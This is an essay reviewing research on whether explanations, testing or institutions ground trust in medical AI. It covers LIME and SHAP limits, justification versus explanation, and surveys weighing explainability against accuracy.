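Durán and Jongsma stress that a justified belief does not settle what to do. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both may be justified in believing the prediction.

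### How LIME and SHAP work, and where they fail

Durán and Jongsma argue that adding an explanation to a tested black box does not solve the problem of trust, because the explanation comes from another algorithm, which the doctor has no more reason to believe than the first. If she needs a third algorithm to check the second, she will need a fourth to check the third, and so on.

But reliabilism offers a possible answer to this objection. Developers could test how closely the explaining program matches the system it is supposed to describe, and doctors could then trust it based on its record. It is harder to say whether the popular explaining programs would pass such a test. The objection also doesn't apply to an interpretable model, which needs no second program.

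Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, discuss two methods of explaining a black box's outputs, LIME and SHAP. LIME explains one case at a time. It feeds the black box many slightly altered copies of the case, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them, giving the closest copies the most influence. The user sees the weights in that formula. The formula may not match the black box far from that case, just as a straight line can match a curve closely at one point but not everywhere.

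An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a black box predicts a patient's risk of death from body temperature, using the hidden rule

R(x) = 10 + 4x²

where x is the number of degrees above 37°C (negative if the patient is colder) and R is the risk in per cent. Fever and chill both raise the risk. A patient arrives with a temperature of 38°C, so x = 1 and R = 14. The slope of the curve is 8x, which is 8 at this point, so the tangent is

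L(x) = 14 + 8(x − 1) = 6 + 8x

If LIME samples only temperatures close to 38°C, its line will nearly match this tangent. The doctor will learn that each extra degree adds about eight percentage points of risk. The table compares LIME's line with the black box.

| Temperature | Risk from the black box | Risk from the tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 38.1°C | 14.84% | 14.8% |
| 38°C | 14% | 14% |
| 37°C | 10% | 6% |
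| 40°C | 46% | 30% |
| 35°C | 26% | −10% |

The line is very accurate near 38°C, but it understates the danger of a high fever and gives an impossible answer for a chilled patient. A patient at 35°C would get the opposite explanation, because the slope there is −16 and each extra degree appears to lower the risk. At 37°C the slope is zero, so temperature would seem not to matter. Each explanation is correct for small changes around one patient, but none of them shows that the risk rises on both sides of 37°C.

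The doctor cannot tell from the explanation which system she is using. A different black box with the rule 6 + 8x would produce the same explanation at 38°C but rate the coldest patients as the safest. If temperature is the only variable, she could collect explanations at many temperatures and sketch the curve, but this is rarely practical with hundreds of variables that affect one another.

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the patient's characteristics and the winnings are the prediction. The method adds the characteristics one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average contribution. The credits add up to the prediction.

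Suppose a black box puts the risk of bleeding at 10% for a patient who takes neither of two drugs, 10% for a patient who takes only one, and 50% for a patient who takes both. One way to explain the 50% is to start with a patient who takes neither drug, add the drugs one at a time, and average each drug's contribution over both orders. The first drug added contributes nothing and the second contributes 40 points, so each drug averages 20 points. These contributions give the correct total, 10 + 20 + 20 = 50, but a doctor might conclude from them that stopping one drug would reduce the risk to 30%. It would actually fall to 10%, because the added risk comes entirely from the combination, which the explanation hides.

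Mayo quotes a 2021 article by Babic and others that called the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold". She agrees that well-designed trials are needed where feasible, but thinks that explaining programs may still help people find faults in a system or contest its decisions. In the fever example, a doctor who learned that the system treated warming as dangerous for one patient and helpful for another would at least know that its rule was not linear. Mayo also quotes David Watson, who complains that these methods do not estimate their own error rates, though he hopes this can be fixed. Until it is, a doctor has little basis for deciding when to believe an explanation.

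### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by AI decisions need justifications more than explanations. They rely on a philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish for a free and easy test explains what he did but does not justify it, because he put other people at risk when he could have gone to his doctor.

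They compare the review of AI decisions to an appeals court. An appeals judge considers whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, not whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favoured the police. Similarly, a patient called Tom who is low in the queue for a kidney should receive reasons that bear on whether his place is fair, which might include his need, his chance of surviving surgery and an assurance that his race played no part. According to Babic and colleagues, programs like LIME and SHAP are supposed to reveal the system's motivating reasons but don't, and they don't reliably track moral considerations either.

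On this view, a system that is reliable and justifiable can deserve trust even if nobody understands it. Babic and colleagues argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. They use paracetamol to show that it is not necessary, much as others use lithium. To show that it is not sufficient, they imagine a simple and fully transparent rule for allocating organs. Anyone who understood this rule would trust it less, because although it weighs all the proper factors, it also reduces the chance of fair treatment by a tenth for any patient who drives a red sports car.

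The example counts against the idea that transparency always produces trust, but it also shows why someone might want to see the rule. Suppose the same penalty were hidden in a black box and one patient in 500 drove such a car. Average survival after transplants would hardly change, and an auditor would find the penalty only if they thought to record what patients drive. People would go on trusting a system that did not deserve it. A defender of explanation would therefore count it as a success that people lose trust when they can see the rule.

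The legal comparison has a weakness too. A trial judge writes the opinion that the appeals court reviews, and lawyers can hold her to its reasoning in later cases. Because a black box provides no written reasons, hospital staff would have to write Tom's justification afterwards, and their reasons would not affect how the system ranked the next patient. Babic and colleagues themselves warn against justifications that serve only to placate people.

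Their approach is more convincing for patterns of decisions. They describe a queue in which 50 older white patients in poor health all rank ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. A reviewer who knows nothing about the algorithm can see that this ranking needs to be justified.

### Who decides what counts as a good outcome?

Someone has to choose the standard by which a test measures success. Suppose a system predicts sepsis in premature babies, and 20 in every 1,000 will develop it (these numbers and those that follow are made up). At a sensitive setting, the system raises the alarm for 19 of the 20 and for 200 healthy babies. At a cautious setting, it raises the alarm for 14 of the 20 and for 40 healthy babies. The cautious setting is much more accurate, with 954 cases right compared with 799, but it misses five more sick babies. People have to make this kind of choice for any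 system that raises alarms, and they can't make it on accuracy alone.

People can also disagree about whether a trial's result is worth having. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, studied AI assistance in 1,356 people having the bowel examined for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI significantly increased detection only in an exploratory subgroup, mainly by finding tiny growths, and guidelines therefore called for more frequent check-ups. One patient might welcome the closer monitoring, while another might see only more unpleasant examinations for growths that would probably have done no harm.

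Véliz and colleagues worry that a black box can conceal such choices. If it recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient cannot tell whether the recommendation assumes that she would accept severe pain for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma think the problem is the single recommendation, not opacity. They would have the system rank several suitable treatments, and either doctors or the system would explain the risks and side effects, so that the patient could choose by her own values.

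Their remedy works when the developer chose the goal openly. A hospital can publish the alarm setting for sepsis, or state that a system ranks treatments by expected survival, without explaining how the system works internally. The remedy works less well if the system learned from doctors' past prescriptions, because it may have absorbed the doctors' unwritten compromises between survival and suffering. A ranked list would still reflect those compromises, and might leave out the treatment a particular patient would have preferred.

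Babic and colleagues say that a justification should fit society's moral commitments, but they do not settle which commitments should prevail. They would not let a machine decide, and they reject majority vote because slavery was wrong however many people supported it. They also expect the answer to vary with the setting. For example, allocating scarce vaccines at random might be acceptable in an emergency, while allocating kidneys that way would ordinarily be wrong. Tests can show what each policy would achieve, but people still have to choose a policy, and patients have to decide whether to trust those people.

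## The view that trust rests on people and institutions

On a third view, trust in AI rests on the people who vouch for it and the institutions behind them. Most people do not read trials, and they learn of test results only through someone they already trust. The woman with the suspicious mammogram, for example, has probably never heard of the Swedish screening trial. If she believes that such models work, it is because her radiologist told her so or because she assumes that the hospital would not use an untested one.

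This view and London's make different predictions. Suppose a model has excellent test results, and newspapers then reveal that the regulator who approved it took bribes over other products. Trust based on the results would survive, because they are as good as before, but trust based on the regulator would fall, for good and bad tools alike. London could accept that the public would lose trust, since his claim is about what doctors and regulators should go by, while the institutional view starts from how people come to trust.

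### Medicine's arrangements as a model

Feldman and Aldana, writing with Kara Stein, call health care the perfect place to learn to trust AI, although lives are at stake there. If patients trust treatments they do not understand, something other than understanding must produce that trust, and society might be able to build it for AI. They describe the task as creating "structures and expertise" that give people confidence in how decisions are made and in the integrity of information.

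The patient who takes lithium already benefits from such structures. His psychiatrist had to qualify, and she can lose her licence. A regulator reviewed the drug, a pharmacist checks the prescription, and a laboratory measures the level in his blood, because lithium is poisonous at doses not far above those that help. Each of them can catch a mistake that he would miss, and he doesn't need to know how lithium works to be protected.

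Medical AI has some of these protections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI devices by September 2024, according to *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*. The same article describes continuing hesitancy about routine use, which it attributes to doubts about the tools' creators as well as the tools. An October 2025 report in the medical journal *JAMA* called for wider FDA oversight and better ways to measure whether AI works in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*. The comparison with medicine therefore supports building such institutions more than it supports trusting medical AI now.

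The argument also relies on elimination, which is risky because ruling out understanding still leaves several possible reasons for trust. Patients who do not understand a drug may trust it because of a regulator, because they felt better the last time they took it, or because a sister takes it, and only evidence about patients can show which reasons apply.

### When explanation fails between willing people

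Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* without relying on medicine's history. They argue that explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly, because time is limited.

One of their examples is an engineer explaining a random forest to a doctor. Doctors are used to seeking second opinions, so the engineer could use that practice to explain a method that pools many decision trees. But the engineer may begin with the mathematics, and the conversation may end before he thinks of second opinions, even though he and the doctor share enough knowledge for the explanation to work.

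The model treats explanation as a search, in five steps.

1. The explainer's knowledge is a network of N_R concepts, one of which is the thing to be explained. Links join concepts that fit together.
2. The listener already knows N_K of these concepts, though not the one to be explained. At the start, neither side knows which concepts they share.
3. The explainer tries one concept at a time. As soon as he hits on a shared one, he can lead the listener from there to the target, and the explanation succeeds.
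4. Success brings both sides a benefit B, and attempt number t costs them c(t) in time and effort.
5. After each failure, they revise their estimate of how much they share and decide whether to go on.

Truong and colleagues assume that every concept is linked to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order. The expected number of attempts is then

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

An expert with 300 concepts who shares nine of them with the listener needs 30 attempts on average. If he shares only one, he needs 150. If he knows 3,000 concepts and still shares only nine, he needs 300. More expertise makes explanation harder unless the number of shared concepts grows with it.

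The two sides should continue only while

B × μ_t / (N_R − t) > c(t)

where μ_t is their current estimate of the number of shared concepts. The fraction is the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

Suppose they initially think that any amount of overlap is equally likely. They would then give the first attempt a one in two chance of success, and after each failure their estimate would fall, to one in three, then one in four, and so on. If success is worth 100 and each attempt costs 15 (invented figures), they should stop after five failures, because a sixth attempt, with an estimated one in seven chance, is worth only about 14. If they in fact share nine of the expert's 300 concepts, there is an 86% chance that all five attempts will miss, so they will probably give up, rationally, without finding any of the nine.

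People who are sure that they share ten concepts will keep trying for longer, because each failure leaves the same ten among fewer candidates. In the same way, someone who is certain that her keys are in the house becomes more hopeful as she rules out rooms.

When an explanation fails, the user has to reject the system's output or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always need trust to use complex AI. Their model supports a weaker conclusion than the word "inevitable" in their title, because trust is not one of its variables and users can always reject the output. The model's explainer also searches blindly, whereas a good teacher asks what the student already knows, and a language model trained on human writing can probably guess many of the concepts a doctor will recognise. Truong and colleagues call their fully linked network a best case because real knowledge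 is patchier and harder to search, but patchiness can help an explainer who knows which parts are familiar to the listener. Their model fits best where time is short, as it is in most medical appointments.

The paper also does not treat trust as a good substitute for understanding. Someone who accepts a result on trust cannot easily adapt it or teach it to others. The paper also warns that a language model could win trust with fluent but spurious explanations, after which users would ask for fewer of them. Trust does have one advantage, according to the paper, because people who accept only what connects with their existing knowledge limit what they can learn. The paper recommends establishing trustworthiness through independent checks and a track record in a particular field, much as people came to trust calculators. Somebody has to carry out those checks and keep the record, so the proposal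 depends on institutions too.

### What clinicians look for

Doctors are a harder test for the institutional view than patients, because they could judge the evidence for themselves. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) had 275 Spanish health professionals rate 16 imaginary scenarios involving clinical AI. Team consensus had a large effect on their trust (a coefficient of 0.64), while the system's stated accuracy had a small one (0.10). This is a problem for the view that test results produce trust. A stated figure may have little effect if nobody vouches for it, as the institutional view would predict. But explainability mattered about as much as consensus (0.63), and familiarity with the interface had the largest effect (0.71), even though it is not evidence that a system works.

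Evidence from interviews is also mixed. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed conversations from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians cared more about how to act on an output and learned what a system was good for partly by experimenting with it. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, clinicians also wanted their institution's endorsement, along with clinical explanations and local tests. One senior cardiologist would not fully trust a system until it had proved safe with his own hospital's patients.

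Even people who insist on explanations may look for someone to confirm them. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 42 of 46 radiologists called explainability a necessary condition for trust, which seems to contradict the institutional view. But the features they most often chose as making a model explainable and trustworthy were openness about how developers had prepared the data and trained the model, and a way to give feedback. Openness about data and training is a form of transparency, but it doesn't explain a result. Sixteen residents and ten senior radiologists said they would study the explanation if a model contradicted their own diagnosis, but many of the seniors would also ask colleagues or consult the literature.

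### Does trust in a doctor extend to her tools?

Blackman and Veerapen quote one author who says that patients trust technology if their doctors recommend it, and another who replies that trust is not "so easily transferred". Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, agrees with the second. A doctor can recognise that a patient is frightened and will answer for her mistakes, but an algorithm does neither. Once a doctor has followed an algorithm's advice, it may also be unclear who is responsible for the result.

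Distrust of an AI tool may extend to the doctor who uses it. *Who do you trust more, AI or your doctor*, a blog post by the software company Orion Health, describes a large American study by Reis and colleagues. People in the study were less willing to book an appointment with doctors who described using AI, and rated them as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic than doctors who did not mention it. Bottrell (2026), in *The Use of AI in Clinical Contexts Could Harm Trust*, fears a similar effect in Canada, where Ontario's medical regulator permits and in some cases encourages clinical AI while patients remain hesitant.

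A defender can reply that a patient doesn't have to trust a scalpel, only the surgeon who chooses and handles it. But the people in the American study apparently doubted that a doctor who used AI was exercising good judgement. The question about appointments suggests that they were rating strangers, so they might have been less suspicious of a doctor they knew. A scalpel is also easier to check than an AI model. A surgeon can tell when the blade is blunt, but a radiologist who sees only the model's rating may have no sign that the model has gone wrong.

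### Institutions that do not deserve trust

Consistent with this view, women's trust in radical mastectomy rested on people and institutions, but it was misplaced. They trusted the surgeons who performed the operation, and the profession vouched for it for decades.

Institutions may also endorse a tool for reasons unrelated to its quality. *No longer morally justifiable*, a study in medical anthropology, describes caregivers who saw AI as the only way to reduce unacceptable waiting times. They came to define good care as not keeping patients waiting, and began using the technology in riskier ways. A patient would have seen only that the hospital had approved the technology.

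Trust of this kind can also be circular. *Beyond the algorithm* draws on sociologists who hold that people trust a health system because of its doctors, and trust the doctors because of the system. That works well as long as somebody has checked the tool. But if the doctors assume the hospital checked it, and the hospital assumes the regulator did, everyone may trust a tool that nobody has checked.

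An institution's endorsement of an AI tool is informative only to the extent that the institution would have withheld it from a bad tool. Suppose that 60 of every 100 tools submitted for approval work well. A strict regulator approves all 60 and mistakenly approves 10 of the other 40, so about 86% of its approved tools are good. A lax regulator gives the same stamp to all 100, so only 60% of its approved tools are good.

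Defenders can therefore answer the objection by saying which institutions deserve trust. Journalists and patients' groups who cannot evaluate an algorithm can still find out how often a regulator rejects algorithms, whether it withdraws approvals and who pays its staff. Institutions can also correct themselves, as medicine did when trials discredited radical mastectomy. But that correction was slow and came from tests, so defenders who give this reply partly concede London's point about testing.

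### What the experts have to see

The people who vouch for an AI system need grounds for doing so. If a regulator needs to inspect the system before approving it, transparency is still necessary, but for experts rather than patients.

This is correct, but experts may not need the kind of transparency that defenders of explanation usually mean. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends the use of at least lower-risk systems that nobody can explain, provided that they pass rigorous performance tests and that public bodies can review them. It responds to the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that unexplainable AI violates the democratic requirement that public decisions rest on reasons citizens can share. The article separates two versions of that requirement. The first requires officials to know how the AI works, and it faces the same difficulties as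 other calls for explainability. The second requires them to give reasons for permitting the AI in a given setting, which they can do by citing its tests and safeguards, even if nobody can explain the AI. The article also notes that researchers have found biases in systems they could not explain, and it accepts that explaining programs can be one of an auditor's tools. The pneumonia project suggests that auditors will sometimes need them, because accuracy figures alone would not have exposed the pattern for asthma.

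Explanation can also be more feasible when experts are the ones who have to understand it. In Truong and colleagues' model, a patient who shares nine of a developer's 300 concepts needs 30 attempts on average, while an official who shares 59 needs five. The official also has weeks to work through an explanation, compared with minutes for the patient, and her understanding can serve everyone who uses the system.

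Patients still have to decide whether to trust the official. If another expert vouches for her, they have to decide whether to trust that expert too, so at some point they need something they can observe for themselves. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises a proposal by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who think that telling patients about every AI tool would overwhelm them and erode trust. They propose that health care organisations be open about their use of AI in general and involve patients in governing it. Whether to tell a patient about a particular tool would depend on how much physical harm it could do and whether she could act on the information. By the second test, the woman with the mammogram should probably hear about the model, because she could ask for another radiologist to read her scan.

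## Do explanations make people trust AI more?

People tend to trust an AI system slightly more when it comes with an explanation. This gives the psychological claim some support, but it doesn't show that the extra trust goes to systems that deserve it, or that people care more about explanation than about accuracy or having a doctor in charge. When researchers make people choose between these, people's preferences depend heavily on which options the researchers offer.

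### A weak correlation across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as 0.194. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the results. On the scale they quote, anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak.

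Suppose users are split in half by how explainable their system is, and again by how much they trust it. If explainability and trust were unrelated, 50% of the people with the more explainable systems would be in the more trusting half. With a correlation of 0.196, about 56% would be, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the variance (0.009) implies that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.095, so in most settings the correlation would lie between 0.01 and 0.38. The average is therefore little help to a developer who wants to predict how an explanation would affect trust in her own system, because the effect might be almost nothing or a noticeable improvement.

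A correlation also cannot show that explanations cause trust. A user who likes a system may rate it highly on everything, including how well it explains itself. Careful developers may produce both better explanations and more accurate systems, and users might be responding to the accuracy. Of the 90 studies, 30 measured trust through interviews or observation, whose results are hard to convert into a correlation.

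Atf and Lewis describe a project in which residents of a district in Vienna helped to create a tool that calculated their personal carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of the tool's data and methods, but this explanation barely affected their intention to use it. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it rather than a company, as the institutional view would predict.

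### Adding an explanation to the same system

Experiments can test whether explanations cause people to trust a system more by presenting the same system with and without an explanation. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) did this with a loan-approval game. Some participants saw only the system's recommendations. Others also saw a list of the factors that mattered most, a more detailed explanation, or an interactive explanation that they could question. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with the list of factors, 3.87 with the detailed explanation and 4.22 with the interactive one.

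A rise of 1.24 points would be very large, but only 15 people took part, or about four for each version. Their ratings varied so much that a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the interactive explanation and no explanation runs from 0.1 to 2.4 points. Sunny states that 15 participants were enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but detecting one across four groups normally takes well over 100. The estimate is therefore unreliable, though it justifies running a larger experiment.

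The type of explanation may also matter less than Sunny's averages suggest. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg-cooking machine with advice from an AI system. Explaining the advice improved their success, comprehension and confidence, and the format (a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text) made little difference. However, none of the explanations was interactive, and confidence is not quite the same as trust.

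In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) describe a larger experiment on trust itself. They showed 128 people seven AI systems, including ones that predicted heart attacks, assessed credit risk and looked for faults in circuit boards. Each system came with a chart like those LIME or SHAP produces. Participants saw each chart both alone and with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in an order that varied between participants. Average trust in the predictions was 3.76 out of 5 with the chart alone and 4.01 with the text added.

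This increase of about a quarter of a point is unlikely to be due to chance. Trust rose for all seven systems, although the rise was too small to be statistically significant for the one that predicted people's jobs. The increase was similar (0.28 points) among the 75 of the 128 participants who passed all the attention checks. The increase was larger among people who seldom used tools for explaining AI. Truss and colleagues had found a similar increase of 0.30 points in an earlier group of 63 people, using text from an older model.

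The charts were themselves explanations, so the experiment measured the effect of adding words to a chart, not the effect of adding an explanation to a bare prediction. The language model was also told to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards reported that heat maps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%, which London would regard as test evidence. Trust rose most for the circuit-board system and one other. Some of the increase may therefore have come from learning that the system worked, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of learning how it worked.

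### The feeling of understanding

Explanations may raise trust by giving people the sense that they understand a system. Researchers call this sense perceived understanding, and it may differ from how well people actually understand the system. Truss and colleagues measured it by asking participants whether they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works". The average answer rose from 3.61 to 3.96 when the text was present.

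They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The calculation here has three parts.

1. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points.
2. Each additional point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 additional points of trust.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.239, the part of the increase in trust that ran through perceived understanding.

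The total increase in trust was 0.255 points, so

0.255 = (0.351 × 0.682) + 0.016

The remaining 0.016 is too small to distinguish from zero. In this analysis, nearly all the added trust came from people feeling that they understood.

The weak point is the link between understanding and trust. The experiment varied only the text, and participants rated their own understanding and trust with one question each. Someone in a generous mood might have rated both higher. Trust may also produce a feeling of understanding, since people probably look less hard for gaps in an account they already believe. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a cause. They also did not test what participants had learned, so the text may have improved people's understanding or only made them think they understood more.

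Earlier experiments by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge show that this opinion can be wrong, and not only about AI. The researchers asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. The average was 5.08 for the doctor and 3.99 for the algorithm. After people tried to write down the steps involved, their average rating fell to 4.52 for the doctor but only to 3.83 for the algorithm. People had apparently overestimated how well they understood the doctor, and discovered this when they tried to explain what she did.

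The same researchers found that a simple diagram of how the diagnosis was made could almost close the gap. People who didn't see it rated their understanding of the algorithm 1.10 points lower than their understanding of the doctor, but the difference was 0.08 among those who did. The difference in their willingness to use the two also shrank, from 0.57 to 0.01. In a companion experiment, the diagram reduced the gap in perceived understanding from 0.70 to 0.22, but people were still 0.58 points less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, so something besides perceived understanding must have made them reluctant.

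The diagrams did not have to reveal much. In one, the user photographs a mole, and the algorithm compares it with a library of harmless and cancerous moles and rates it as low or high risk. This is accurate, but it would not help anyone spot a mistake like the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. The researchers also tested two online advertisements for a real skin cancer app. People clicked on the one that mentioned comparing the shape, size and colour of moles 6.36% of the time, and on the one that said only that the algorithm checked for cancer 3.29% of the time. Clicks show interest rather than trust, but they do record what people did, which a questionnaire does not.

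*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* reports a similar effect in a hospital pharmacy, where adding an explanation to the consent form increased patients' trust in an AI service for preparing intravenous drugs. It also cites an analysis of a skin cancer app in which 57% to 64% of the descriptions were about performance and only 21% were about how the app worked. If perceived understanding matters, companies that advertise only accuracy may be missing an inexpensive way to win users.

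These findings complicate the comparison with medicines. Afroogh and colleagues asked why we should blame distrust of AI on a lack of explanations when patients trust medicine without understanding it. One possible answer is that patients believe they understand medicine. If so, AI and medicine might differ more in how well people think they understand them than in how well they actually do. The experiments support this answer for a doctor's diagnosis, which people can picture as someone looking closely at a mole. They do not show whether patients who take lithium also believe they understand how it works.

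This gives only limited support to defenders of explanation. Caruana and colleagues wanted explanations that would expose what a model had learned, and such explanations may be long and difficult to read. A diagram that makes people feel informed can raise trust without showing them what the model learned.

### Effects on clinicians

Doctors know more about diagnosis than most participants in these experiments, so explanations may be less likely to reassure them. Rosenbacke's 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found only 10 studies that had tested how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five reported that trust increased and three found no significant effect. In the other two, trust could go up or down depending on the explanation. Clear, brief and clinically relevant explanations tended to increase trust,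 while complicated or contradictory ones could reduce it.

A count like this gives every study the same weight, although their sizes were very different. Two studies that reported an increase had 10 and 295 physicians, and one that found no effect had 13, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. The study of 295 Taiwanese physicians asked whether they intended to use a system, which is not quite the same as trusting it. Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all 10 studies. The search ended in March 2023, before doctors had much experience with language models that can explain their answers in conversation.

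The review partly supports Hatherley and colleagues, who argue that doctors may not use an accurate black box. Some explanations make clinicians more willing to trust a system. But a hospital that chose a less accurate system because it came with explanations could not count on its doctors trusting it more, since a confusing explanation might make them trust it less.

### When people have to choose

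Most people will probably say they want an explanation if they have to give up nothing for it, so it is more revealing to ask what they would give up. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), which Rueda and colleagues cite on transplants, put this question to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. The 36 jurors spent five days hearing experts and discussing the evidence, then chose between three imaginary systems in four situations. The table shows the percentage who voted for each system.

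| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than an expert, full explanation | 0 | 3 | 19 | 42 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 14 | 6 | 56 | 36 |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 86 | 92 | 25 | 22 |

In health care, the jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy to explanations. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, they thought people could use an explanation, for example to write a better application or to avoid reoffending. Some also doubted that any AI could predict reoffending, so they may not have believed the system was as accurate as they were told. The witnesses may have influenced the jurors too. In the medical cases, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support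 worker for people with strokes. In the other two, they heard from people who would use the system but not from people it would be used to assess.

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from seven studies with 2,475 participants. In the first study, 170 people rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 uses, even if it performed accurately. Parole decisions received the highest ratings and organising photographs among the lowest. People generally cared more about explanation when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce. But when they had to give up some accuracy to get an explanation, they were most likely to put accuracy first in these same situations.

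This agrees with the juries' votes on kidneys, which are scarce and a matter of life and death. It does not fit their votes on criminal justice, where the stakes were also high but only 22% chose the most accurate system. When the stakes are high, people have reason to want both accuracy and an explanation. Which matters more to them may depend on whether the person affected could act on the explanation.

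A Danish survey from the same period seems to contradict the juries on health care. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 people to choose repeatedly between hospital AI systems that differed in six respects. Whether a doctor remained responsible for the decision carried 46.8% of the weight in their choices, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only 6.6%. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) adapted the survey for 596 people in Singapore and found broadly similar weights: 31.5% for responsibility, 27.7% for explanation and about 9% for performance.

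These percentages depend on the range of options, because they reflect how much more people like the best version of each feature than the worst. In both surveys the worst AI was as good as a doctor, while the worst explanation was none at all. Ploug and colleagues recognise that including worse systems would probably have made performance count for more.

Their figures also show that the conflict with the juries is smaller than it looks. The survey scores each option by how much it attracted people.

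| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| As explainable as a doctor's decision | 1.106 |
| Less explainable than a doctor's decision | −0.270 |
| No explanation | −0.836 |
| Much better than a doctor | 0.267 |
| As good as a doctor | −0.319 |

Most jurors gave up a partial explanation for better-than-expert accuracy. In the Danish results, going from a limited explanation to none lowers the score by 0.566 points, while going from a doctor's level of performance to a much better one raises it by 0.586. An average Dane would therefore have been almost indifferent to this trade. The Danes placed a high value on an explanation as good as a doctor's, but the juries were not offered a system with both a full explanation and an expert's accuracy. The two groups still differed, because jurors chose the unexplained system by a large majority rather than narrowly. The jurors' five days of discussing what a missed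 stroke does to a patient may account for some of this difference.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which patients asked specifically about dermatology also gave explanation more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% versus 20.6%). Among patients who had already used AI, the figures were 29.5% and 16.0%, so familiarity did not seem to reduce their interest in explanations. In the survey, 41.6% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions. These patients could still accept a system that only their doctor understood.

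### A rash, a photograph and six facts about the AI

A recent American study appears to show that accuracy matters for trust in AI, but it didn't test whether explanations do. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, which an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The visits differed in the AI's performance, its training data, whether a clinician was present, and whether the AI had approval from the FDA, the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American medical centre) or the local hospital.

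Performance had the largest effect. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that was better than a specialist than one that was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, representative training data 11.9, approval by the FDA or the Mayo Clinic 11.1 each, and approval by the local hospital 7.8. Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern.

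These results help explain why performance mattered so little in Denmark and Singapore. An AI as good as a general practitioner gained 19.1 of the 32.5 points. Making it better than a specialist added only 13.4, less than the presence of a clinician added. People seem to care most about avoiding an AI that is worse than their doctor, and the Danish and Singaporean surveys had ruled that out.

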